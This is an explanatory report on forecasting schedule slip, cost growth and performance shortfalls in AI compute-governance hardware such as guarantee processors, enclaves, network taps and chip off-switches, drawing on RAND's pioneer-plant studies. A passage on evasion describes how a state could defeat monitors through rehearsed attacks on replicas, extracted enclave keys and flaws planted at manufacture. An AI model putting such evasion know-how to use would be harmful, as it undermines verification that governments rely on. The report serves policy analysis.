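# Forecasting Delays, Cost Overruns and Performance Shortfalls in New AI Governance Hardware

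## What is AI governance hardware, and what counts as a shortfall?

AI governance hardware is equipment that verifies or enforces compliance with rules on how people use AI computing power. It includes chips, enclosures, sensors and network devices. One kind would let an export agency check which country a chip is in. Another would help a government confirm that a treaty partner has not secretly trained a powerful AI model. Some simple versions are in use today, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many others, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

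Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, which run together in data centres for months. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are not easy to copy, and a handful of companies control the supply of advanced ones. For these reasons, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware as a promising place to apply rules.

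Those rules are hard to check across borders because a government is unlikely to restrain its own AI programme on trust, and it won't want to show a rival its models and code. Hardware might help by proving a narrow fact while keeping the rest private. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four call for both verification features on the chips and monitoring devices beside them. Seven include some form of hardware control if we also count kill switches, limits on the bandwidth between chips, and licences in the chips' firmware (their built-in control software).

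### The main devices

Software for chips that customers already own needs the least new engineering. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US export control agency, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

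Location verification can also work by timing signals. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The regulator learns roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged this approach feasible, though with significant shortcomings.

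Retrofits are devices that technicians add to existing servers or data centres. One example is a network tap, which records the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and sends only the hashes to the treaty partner. The partner later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original data for them inside a secure facility. Computers there check that the data match the hashes and that the declared work accounts for the data. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is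 false, 3,200 checks give about a 96 percent chance.

A treaty partner could use tapped traffic to check that a data centre runs only approved models, or that no unreported training is under way. Both examples come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A tap at the edge of the building has a narrower use, which is to make the results of secret computation hard to smuggle out. It does not directly prevent the computation.

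Power sensors measure the electricity that chips draw. A treaty partner can use the readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare the total with what the operator declared. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and found no published study of how often such readings would raise false alarms.

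A guarantee processor is a separate secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its traffic against agreed rules. In the design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a sealed enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can then sign a summary showing, for instance, that training a certain model took fewer than a given number of operations. A treaty partner can learn this without seeing the exact number or the model. The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a third party might be able to retrofit servers by replacing their network cards, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need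 redesigned hardware next to the chip.

Functions designed into new chips require the most new engineering. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block would disable its part of the chip unless the owner kept renewing a signed licence, so a regulator could expect a stolen chip to stop working once its licence ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip. However, chip designers would have to cooperate, the work would probably take years, and nobody could add the blocks to chips already sold.

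### Enclaves, attestation and seals

Many of these devices depend on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment. Its main use in governance is attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed record of its identity, its software or what it has run.

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with the secret key. A regulator can remotely check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software.

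Enclaves have two weaknesses. An enclave makes a false record hard to produce, but Petrie and Aarne note that it does not stop the owner from running different software that keeps no record. Also, anyone who extracts the enclave's key can sign false statements that look exactly like true ones, and researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves.

Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has physically interfered with it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to go further and withstand interference, or at least make it useless. In the enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose, an intrusion triggers a mechanism that erases the signing key and can also blow microscopic fuses, which ruins the chip.

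The level of tamper protection a treaty needs depends on what its parties promise. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify how chips were used in the past, provided that inspectors visit and that a broken seal has consequences. A promise about future use is harder to enforce, because a government could openly abandon it, remove the monitors and keep the chips. Only hardware that disables the chips before the monitors can be removed would prevent this.

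Opinions differ on how much protection is realistic. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends starting with tamper-evident chips and working toward full tamper-proofing. Ansari instead argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware, and compares it to nuclear inspection. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that anyone will soon achieve full assurance against a highly capable opponent, if ever, and so assumes cameras, sensors or guards around the machines. Some strong enclosures already exist. In 2025, four devices for protecting cryptographic keys, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the relevant US standard, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. But it is unknown how well those devices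 would resist an attack by a state, and a sealed enclosure for an AI accelerator would also have to let out a great deal of heat.

### First-of-a-kind systems and readiness levels

A first-of-a-kind system has at least one essential part that nobody has used at full scale in its intended setting. For forecasting purposes, this includes a familiar security feature that must now withstand a hostile owner. CNAS correctly observes that much of the required technology is already widespread, since similar features keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and help catch cheats in video games. But their makers did not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

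Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven in use). Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms into four bands on this scale, including the following.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring, coarse | Currently deployable | 7–9 |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | 4–6 |
| Attestation with commercial enclaves | Near-term | 4–6 |
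| Attestation that resists a state holding the chip | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | 1 |

Attestation has two rows because the opponent changes the rating. The mechanisms that treaties need most are also, on Ansari's account, the least mature.

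### Three kinds of shortfall

Cost growth is the rise from the estimated cost to the actual cost, adjusted for inflation. If a government budgets $40 million for network taps and pays $60 million in constant prices, the cost has grown by 50 percent. RAND, an American research organisation, instead divides the estimate by the actual cost, which gives 0.67 here. A lower number on RAND's scale means greater cost growth, and 0.5 means the cost doubled.

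How much cost growth matters depends on the device's expected cost. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in hardware costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing. A device expected to add 1 percent could therefore triple in price and still stay within the 5 percent that developers would tolerate under regulation.

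Schedule slip is the actual time to delivery divided by the time first estimated. An enclosure due in two years that takes three has a slip of 1.5. Using this ratio requires a definition of "delivery". For a function built into new chips, delivery could mean the day the first such chip ships or the day these chips have replaced older ones in advanced AI work, and those dates may be years apart.

A performance shortfall is the gap between what designers intended a system to do and what it does in use. If a monitoring system is meant to catch 95 percent of undeclared training runs but catches only 70 percent, the shortfall is 25 percentage points. A failed security guarantee also counts as a shortfall, even if the device otherwise works perfectly.

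### Why performance means something different here

A factory that runs at 70 percent of capacity still produces 70 percent of the goods, and its owners can estimate their financial loss by counting what they ship. A shortfall in a verification device is harder to detect, because a device that a cheater can defeat produces the same reassuring reports as one that works.

Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance that its treaty partner is cheating, and believes that its monitors would catch cheating 95 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, it should lower its estimate to about 1.2 percent (0.2 × 0.05, divided by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8). But if the partner has found a way around the monitors, the clean report carries no information and the probability is still 20 percent. The government might then relax its other precautions, which would leave it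 worse off than with no monitors. Ansari warns of this "false sense of security" and adds that it could delay better alternatives.

Imperfect monitoring can still deter a state that is unsure whether it will be caught. Cankaya draws on the standard result that covert cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if exposed, any detection rate above 20 percent is enough to deter it, so the system that fell from 95 to 70 percent would still be adequate. Often, though, the cheater faces little uncertainty because, as Cankaya also concedes, a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica and use only those that work reliably. If 30 percent of possible methods get past the monitors, a patient cheater looks for one of those, and the 70 percent average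 is then a poor guide to the chance of catching it. Layered defences help because the attack must beat all of them at once.

Whether a device falls short also depends on the opponent. A device that a national laboratory can open may still stop a smuggler or a company dodging licence fees, and Ansari thinks that even a state would find it uneconomic to tamper with thousands of chips one by one. A flaw planted during design or manufacturing is more dangerous because it affects a whole production run. The affected chips need replacing because, as Cankaya and colleagues note, nobody can patch such flaws after deployment.

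A system can also fall short by raising false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. At five million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce five false accusations daily against a compliant partner. Treating each one as a violation would destroy the agreement, but dismissing them as glitches would give a real cheater a ready excuse.

### The inside view and the outside view

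There are two basic ways to forecast any of these shortfalls. Forecasters taking the inside view list the tasks in the project's plan, estimate each one and add up the estimates. Those taking the outside view ask how similar projects turned out. If engineers plan to finish a sealed enclosure in 24 months, and comparable projects typically took one and a half times as long as planned, the outside view gives 36 months. The inside view uses details specific to the project, but it tends to leave out problems that nobody has thought of yet. Past results include the effect of such problems, but they are a good guide only if the past projects are comparable. That is open to dispute for hardware that must withstand a hostile owner.

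## How long do its designers expect it to take?

Designers of governance hardware have published timetables, nearly all of them inside views. Their estimates range from three months for a change to a chip's firmware to about a decade for fully tamper-proof chips to come into wide use.

Firmware is quickest because nobody has to manufacture anything. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposed using firmware alone to enforce renewable licences like those of the embedded off-switches. Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, but warned that an accurate estimate would require details of the chips that are not public. Petrie argued that the change is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds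 of work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a retrofitted secure processor and enclosure would take one to three years, and that new chips would take two to five, including the time to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne expect a retrofitted guarantee processor to take two to four years if it fits easily into current servers.

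Changes to the chips themselves take the longest. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough, and that the new chips would take about 4 more years to become widespread.

| Source and date | Device | Development | Deployment | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Hardened security on new AI chips | 18 months–4 years | About 4 more years | Not given | Leading chip firms do the work |
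| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, April 2024 | Licence check in firmware | 3–6 months | Not given | Not given | The chips already have the needed security features |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Retrofitted processor and enclosure | 1–3 years | Not separate | Not given | Strong political will |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | New chips | 2–5 years in all | Included | Not given | Strong political will |
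| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Not separate | 2–10 person-years | Existing seals, locks and cameras can be adapted |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Full retrofitted system | 2–4 years in all | Included | $10–100 million | Integration is straightforward |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Guarantee processor in new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 more years | Not given | The chipmaker is already at work |
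| Ansari, April 2026 | Several mechanisms | 18 months–4 years | 4 more years | Not given | Taken from CNAS |

In its summary, CNAS estimates 18 months to 4 years for "adequate" hardware security and mentions both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. But its full report gives a longer range, 4 to 8 years, for fully tamper-proof designs. "Adequate" most likely means secure enough for chips that inspectors can visit. This would fit the staged rollout that CNAS proposes, which leaves full tamper-proofing to later generations of chips. A government that wants a treaty to work without inspections should therefore plan on the longer range, which comes to 8 to 12 years after adding four years for deployment.

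### How many independent estimates are there?

The table contains fewer independent estimates than it suggests. Ansari (2026) repeats the figures CNAS published two years earlier and cites CNAS for them, so they are not a new estimate. CNAS estimated how long it would take to secure a chip, but Ansari applies the same range to four mechanisms, including "proof of training", in which a developer logs a training run so that an inspector can replay parts of it. Proof of training is largely a problem of designing cryptographic protocols, and there is no obvious reason why it should take as long as developing a tamper-evident chip.

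The remaining estimates come from a small group of people. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the 2025 reports on guarantee processors. Petrie wrote the firmware proposal and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, and co-wrote the 2025 reports. Scher and Thiergart cite earlier work by both, and Petrie and colleagues thank Scher for comments on their work. These people know the subject well and their estimates may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence because they have read and discussed each other's work.

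The estimates also differ more than they seem to. For new chips, including the time to replace the old stock, Scher and Thiergart give a range of two to five years, while Petrie and Aarne's figures add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years and CNAS's to 5.5 to 8 years. O'Gara and colleagues say only that major changes to accelerator designs could take several years to reach production, which they consider a disadvantage of designs that need such changes.

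### Replacing the old chips

The deployment figures are the best supported, because Petrie and Aarne base theirs on chip sales data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. Petrie and Aarne report that, at that rate, an old generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches.

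If every chip sold after a certain day carries the new device, nobody retires the old chips, and total computing power doubles every 10 months, then the old chips' share of that power after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/10). It falls to 11 percent after 2.7 years and to 4 percent after 3.9. If doubling took 20 months instead, reaching 11 percent would take 5.4 years. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen their estimate, and doubt that the present pace can last beyond 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

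The low end of Scher and Thiergart's range, two years, is hard to accept because Epoch's data imply that chip turnover alone would take longer, not counting design time. Governments could shorten the wait by forcing owners to scrap or hand over old chips, but that would take a lot of political will, even given the substantial amount Scher and Thiergart assume.

Although the old chips' share of the world's computing power falls, in this example they still have as much computing power as the whole world had on the day of the switch. That may not matter to a regulator who cares only about the most advanced models, since their developers will want the newest chips. But it is a serious problem for a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size, because a government could keep its old chips and use them for such runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise warns that a significant fraction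 of the world's computing power would be outside any hardware scheme during the transition.

### The most detailed plan

Petrie and Aarne are the only ones to break the work into tasks. They divide the development of a retrofitted guarantee processor into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Logging and checking what the chips compute | About 24 |
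| Automatic tests of whether the logs comply with a rule | 14 or more |

The total is 52 to at least 92 person-years, with a suggested budget of $10 million to $100 million. The low ends of both ranges work out to about $190,000 per person-year, which would pay for salaries and little else. Since the plan includes manufacturing and testing a processor, $10 million looks too low.

The logging project carries the most research risk. It aims to produce a "compute graph", a record of every operation and data transfer that went into a model. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the results to check the record. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes to the log every second. A cluster of 100,000 would then produce a gigabyte per second, and a cluster of a million would produce ten, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. The devices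 would therefore have to split the analysis among themselves, in a way that depends on the rule. A sophisticated owner might also be able to feed the guarantee processor false readings of the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne say that this approach needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

Each project also depends on the ones before it, although teams can do much of the work in parallel. If each of the four had an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four would do so is 41 percent. The system must then be integrated with real servers, which Petrie and Aarne consider the main uncertainty. If integration also had an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance for all five steps would be 33 percent. If integration proves hard, they expect deployment to have to wait for chip designers to build the system in, which would put the project back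 on the slower timetable for new chips.

The designers aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. Their estimate of two to four years, counted from April 2025, gives a completion date between April 2027 and April 2029, so only a fast project would have met the target.

If the logging project hits a serious obstacle, Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting the schedule by falling back on software that guesses from general patterns whether a workload is allowed. This is sensible engineering, but it replaces a delay with a performance shortfall. If a government had written its treaty around exact records, the device would arrive on time but be unable to produce them.

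Petrie and Aarne also estimate how much of an H100's computing power encryption would use. Encrypting all the data that pass between the chip and its neighbours over Nvidia's fastest links would take roughly 3 percent, encrypting traffic on the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 percent, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory 11 percent. On their rough guide to what AI developers would tolerate, the network option is acceptable in ordinary circumstances, but encrypting the memory traffic would need high-level political backing. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might lower them. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) called for further research on whether the guarantee processor could be secure enough without making the chips much worse value for money.

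### What the timetables leave out

None of the estimates comes with probabilities. A forecaster would want at least a P50 and a P80, the values that the outcome has a 50 or 80 percent chance of staying at or below. The designers say only what "could" happen. CNAS gives a figure of "as little as 18 months", which is plainly a best case, and elsewhere says that developing and deploying its mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. The upper ends are harder to interpret, but it seems safest to read them as slow versions of a project that goes broadly to plan, since none of them allows for a design failing or a sponsor pulling out.

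Nearly all the timetables assume that chipmakers cooperate. CNAS states this assumption explicitly. Petrie's six months for firmware would start only once the manufacturer agreed to sign the new code. Retrofits would reduce this dependence but not eliminate it. The most promising place for a retrofitted guarantee processor is the network card, but large cloud companies have their own custom network hardware, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing it to be costly.

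Several of the proposals also discuss how to obtain this cooperation. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to promise chip firms access to export markets if they add the security features. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for a publicly backed research programme in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These recommendations suggest that neither organisation expects companies to do this work unprompted. The time it takes to pass a law or set up a programme comes on top of the engineering estimates.

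The timetables also leave out certification. Petrie and colleagues point out that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips. Laboratories need one before they can certify an enclosure, and none of the timetables sets aside time to write it. The timetables only partly cover red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system before real opponents do. Petrie and Aarne would "ideally" have outsiders attack the enclosure during development, but they leave security testing of the complete system to follow-up work. CNAS recommends red-teaming and bug bounties as a separate government programme. The omission matters because a good red team will find flaws, and fixing one in the chip's circuits may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

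The largest omission is agreement between rival states. Petrie and colleagues describe what this would involve. The country that designed the system would share its plans and source code, and experts from the other side would review each design decision. They would also take sample devices apart to check them against the plans. Monitors would watch the chip factories. Engineers would then draft a new, internationally approved design and test it extensively.

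None of these steps has a date, and the last one amounts to a second development project. If the new design went into the chips, the world's stock would have to be replaced a second time. Checking the factories is also hard. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture, and they recommend several layers of defence. The published estimates therefore cover only the time needed to produce a device that one country's engineers consider finished. Producing one that its rival would also trust must take longer, and nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

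### What exists now

Ansari's full set of ratings gives a rough picture of how far the field had got by April 2026. It has 26 entries for 20 mechanisms because six appear in two bands, usually one for an easier version and one for a harder version.

| Band | Entries | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 8 | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reports |
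| Near-term | 7 | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with commercial enclaves; external limits on cluster size; wider supply-chain controls |
| Requires R&D | 8 | Operation counters on chips; enclave attestation of AI workloads; proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that resists a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
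| Speculative | 3 | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; bandwidth limits built into chips; remote disablement that other states would accept |

The top band consists of records, inspections, legal controls and ordinary electricity meters, with no new security hardware. The ratings are, as Ansari acknowledges, one researcher's reading of the published literature, and classified or company research may be further ahead. Some ratings may also be out of date. Ansari marks down enclaves on AI chips because they cannot yet cover workloads that run on several chips at once, but this comes from a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, which noted that Nvidia had already suggested it would add the feature in its next generation.

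A few parts exist. In April 2025 Nvidia had an early version of its enclave technology that worked within a single server, though the company did not claim that it would resist sophisticated physical tampering. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using enclaves to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. The guarantee processor's designers had a prototype that took detailed power measurements, but this was far from a sealed device that inspects all of a chip's traffic. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the guarantee processor or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

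Funding has been scarce. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) promised compelling prototypes if there were "a consolidated R&D effort", but the effort that followed was much smaller. In November 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, two funders of work on AI risk, gave about $4 million to projects on guarantee processors. That was less than half the minimum that Petrie and Aarne suggested a few months later. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their reports. By early 2026 no project to build the full system was active, though two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were still working on physical protection for servers and on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

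The clearest progress later in 2026 was in software for existing chips: Nvidia decided in November to require its Fleet Intelligence tool at some foreign cloud companies. This fits the advice in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls the timelines for guarantee processors uncertain and recommends pursuing simpler licensing schemes in parallel.

The stalled funding also affects how to read the table, whose figures count from the day a funded team or a chipmaker starts work. If a full programme to build a retrofitted guarantee processor began in January 2027, its designers' estimate would put deployment between January 2029 and January 2031, provided integration went smoothly.

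## What happened to past first-of-a-kind industrial plants?

Chemical and energy plants provide one of the most detailed records for forecasting how first-of-a-kind engineering projects will turn out. In 1978 RAND began its Pioneer Plants Study for the US Department of Energy, which was preparing to subsidise plants that would turn coal and oil shale into liquid fuel. Cost estimates for such plants had been climbing for a decade, even after adjusting for inflation.

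RAND began with a literature review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979). It found that estimation errors in weapons, public works and energy plants had common causes, including the amount of new technology and how well designers had defined the system when they estimated its cost. Cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten energy plant projects RAND looked at. Companies had built only four of the plants, and three of those ran poorly.

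Ten projects are too few for statistics, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) studied comparable plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Thirty-four firms supplied confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, which had cost a total of $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars. RAND recorded about 400 facts about each plant. Forty of the plants had usable cost estimates, 106 in all, and 43 had usable production records.

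The firms chose which plants to submit. RAND asked them for plants with some new technology, and asked them not to pick a plant solely because its cost or output differed from the plan. The sample also included a few ordinary plants as a baseline.

### Separating bad estimates from bad luck

A plant can cost more than estimated because the estimate was poor or because of events no estimator could have foreseen. RAND wanted to measure only overruns of the first kind, so it adjusted the figures for four outside causes.

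| Outside cause | Estimates affected (of 106) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The firm changed the plant's planned capacity or products | 9 | Rescale the estimate to match the plant it built |
| Inflation differed from the forecast | 90 | Replace forecast inflation with actual inflation |
| New regulations arrived after the estimate | 27 | Subtract the cost of meeting them from the actual cost |
| Strikes, bad weather, shortages and similar events | 24 | Subtract their cost from the actual cost |

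RAND adjusted cost estimates for most changes in capacity using a rule of thumb from the chemical industry that cost is proportional to capacity to the power of 0.6. If a firm priced a plant at $100 million and then doubled its planned capacity, the adjusted estimate would be $100 million × 2^0.6, or about $152 million.

RAND did not adjust for redesigns that were needed to make the plant work. If engineers discovered halfway through that they needed an extra unit to remove impurities, its cost counted as cost growth. This is right for a study of new technology because such discoveries are what make new technology expensive.

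The outside causes explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. Merrow and colleagues had expected changing environmental and safety rules to be a major cause, and admit their expectation was "almost completely wrong". Regulation did make plants more expensive in the 1970s, but the estimators had mostly anticipated this.

RAND generally left out research and development costs, so its figures describe the cost of building a plant once the process has been invented. It also left out estimates that had been lowered on managers' orders, which were usually even further below the actual cost than the estimates they replaced. The published averages therefore probably understate the error when a sponsor is pushing for a low number.

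### How far the estimates fell short

RAND's ratios are the estimated cost divided by the actual cost. The first four columns below come from the study, and the last is a rough calculation from its averages and standard deviations.

| When the firm made the estimate | Number | Error the industry expected | Mean ratio (standard deviation) | Approximate mean of actual cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
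| During research and development | 7 | ±40% | 0.49 (0.23) | 2.5 |
| Before project definition was complete | 18 | ±30% | 0.62 (0.23) | 1.8 |
| At the end of project definition | 30 | ±20% | 0.78 (0.15) | 1.3 |
| With at least 30% of engineering done | 27 | ±10% | 0.83 (0.12) | 1.2 |
| With engineering nearly complete | 24 | ±5% | 0.93 (0.08) | 1.1 |

"Project definition" is the stage at which a firm settles what it will build and where, including the layout, main equipment and site conditions. Nearly all the errors in cost estimates were underestimates, although the industry had assumed that estimates would be too high as often as too low. The lowest estimate was less than a fifth of the actual cost, while the highest was only about 10 percent above it.

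The average plant cost more than 2.04 times its earliest estimate, which is the figure you get by inverting the first ratio (1/0.49). Inverting the mean ratio understates the mean overrun unless every plant has the same ratio, because it gives too little weight to the plants with the largest overruns. Suppose that two plants each have an estimate of $100 million, and that one ends up costing $400 million and the other $133 million. Their ratios are 0.25 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.5. Inverting that mean gives 2, but the plants cost 4 and 1.33 times their estimates, which averages 2.67.

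The exact answer requires the full list of ratios, which RAND doesn't provide because it promised the firms not to publish data on individual plants. A standard approximation is to multiply 1/*m* by 1 + (*s*/*m*)², where *m* is the mean ratio and *s* the standard deviation. For the earliest estimates this gives 2.04 × 1.22, or about 2.5.

RAND had a good reason to divide estimated cost by actual cost, because a few estimates that were far too low would have dominated the statistics if it had divided the other way round. But a government setting a budget has to pay for those cases, so it should care about the last column.

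The figure for the earliest stage is also the least certain, because it comes from only seven estimates. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval for the mean ratio runs from about 0.28 to 0.70.

### What made estimates worse

RAND then looked for facts that firms could know early and that would predict the error. The result was an equation:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*S* + 0.00111*C* − *dD*

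- *N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has used commercially.
- *I* is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with impurities during development.
- *S* is the number of linked steps in the process.
- *C*, which RAND calls inclusiveness, is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers: land, initial supplies and spare parts, and staff costs before opening.
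- *D* is a score for project definition. It runs from 2, for a fully engineered plant on a site the firm has studied, to 8, for a sketch with no site.
- *d* is 0.0401 if someone has proven the process at or near commercial scale, and 0.0636 if it is still in research and development.

Suppose a hypothetical plant is at an early stage. New technology makes up 60 percent of its cost, its process has six steps, and its cost estimate covers one of the three items that are easy to forget.

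| Input | Value | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.122 |
| New technology | 60% | −0.178 |
| Impurity trouble | 3 | −0.064 |
| Steps | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness | 33% | +0.037 |
| Project definition | 7, still in R&D | −0.445 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | **0.40** |

The plant should cost about 2.5 times its estimate (1/0.40). The equation's standard error is 0.083, so one standard error either way gives a range of 2.1 to 3.1 times.

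Now suppose the firm has chosen and studied a site, finished much of the engineering and proven the process, so that the definition score is 3. The last deduction shrinks to 0.120, and the predicted ratio rises to 0.73. The actual cost is about 1.4 times the estimate, with a range of 1.2 to 1.6.

If the plant's true cost is $250 million, the equation implies an early estimate of about $100 million and a later one of about $180 million. Most of the "cost growth" comes from discovering things the plant needed all along. Merrow and colleagues suggest some reasons why vague plans produce low estimates. Estimators leave out items that nobody has told them about. They price the plant for an imaginary site, which tends to be flatter, drier and better connected than real sites. When a plan leaves assumptions open, they can also choose optimistic ones.

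In the example, actual cost would be about 1.8 times the estimate if the firm proved the process but left the project as vaguely defined as before, and about 1.5 times if it defined the project well while the process was still in research and development. So in this case, surveying the site and drawing up detailed plans improves the estimate more than proving the technology does. But firms can rarely do one without the other in practice. None of the estimates in the study reached the best definition score while the process was still in development.

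Poor definition also does more damage when the technology is new, which is why *d* has two values. More recent evidence supports this. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on just under 1,300 innovative projects collected over four decades by Independent Project Analysis (IPA), the consultancy that Merrow went on to lead. IPA scores how well a firm has prepared a project before committing the money. Improving the score by one point reduces cost growth by about 3 percent on a project with standard technology, 6 percent on one with four new steps, and 9 percent on one with five.

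Firms seem to budget little extra for new technology. In IPA's data, each new step adds an average of 3.1 percent to the overrun but only 0.3 percent to the contingency, the reserve for unforeseen costs. Contingencies stay at 8 to 9 percent of the estimate for most projects and average 11 percent for the most innovative. Merrow blames the politics of asking for a larger reserve, not a misunderstanding of the risk by estimators.

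RAND found the same problem in 1981, with no sign that estimates had improved over about 12 years. Many firms kept poor records of past projects. When a project went wrong, they tended to find the immediate cause and conclude that the fault would not recur. They were often right about that particular fault, but something similar usually went wrong in the next pioneer plant.

### How well the plants worked

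RAND divided each plant's average production in months seven to twelve after start-up by its design capacity. Firms normally assumed a figure of 85 to 95 percent, to allow for maintenance. Of the 43 plants, 22 fell short of 85 percent. The average was 72 percent, and almost a quarter of the plants produced half their design capacity or less. Firms later gave up on reaching the original target at many of these, and most reported losing money on them.

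The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent, while the other 34 averaged 66 percent. New technology, then, is what separates the good performers from the bad ones, though a second equation shows that it is not the only factor:

output = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*Z*

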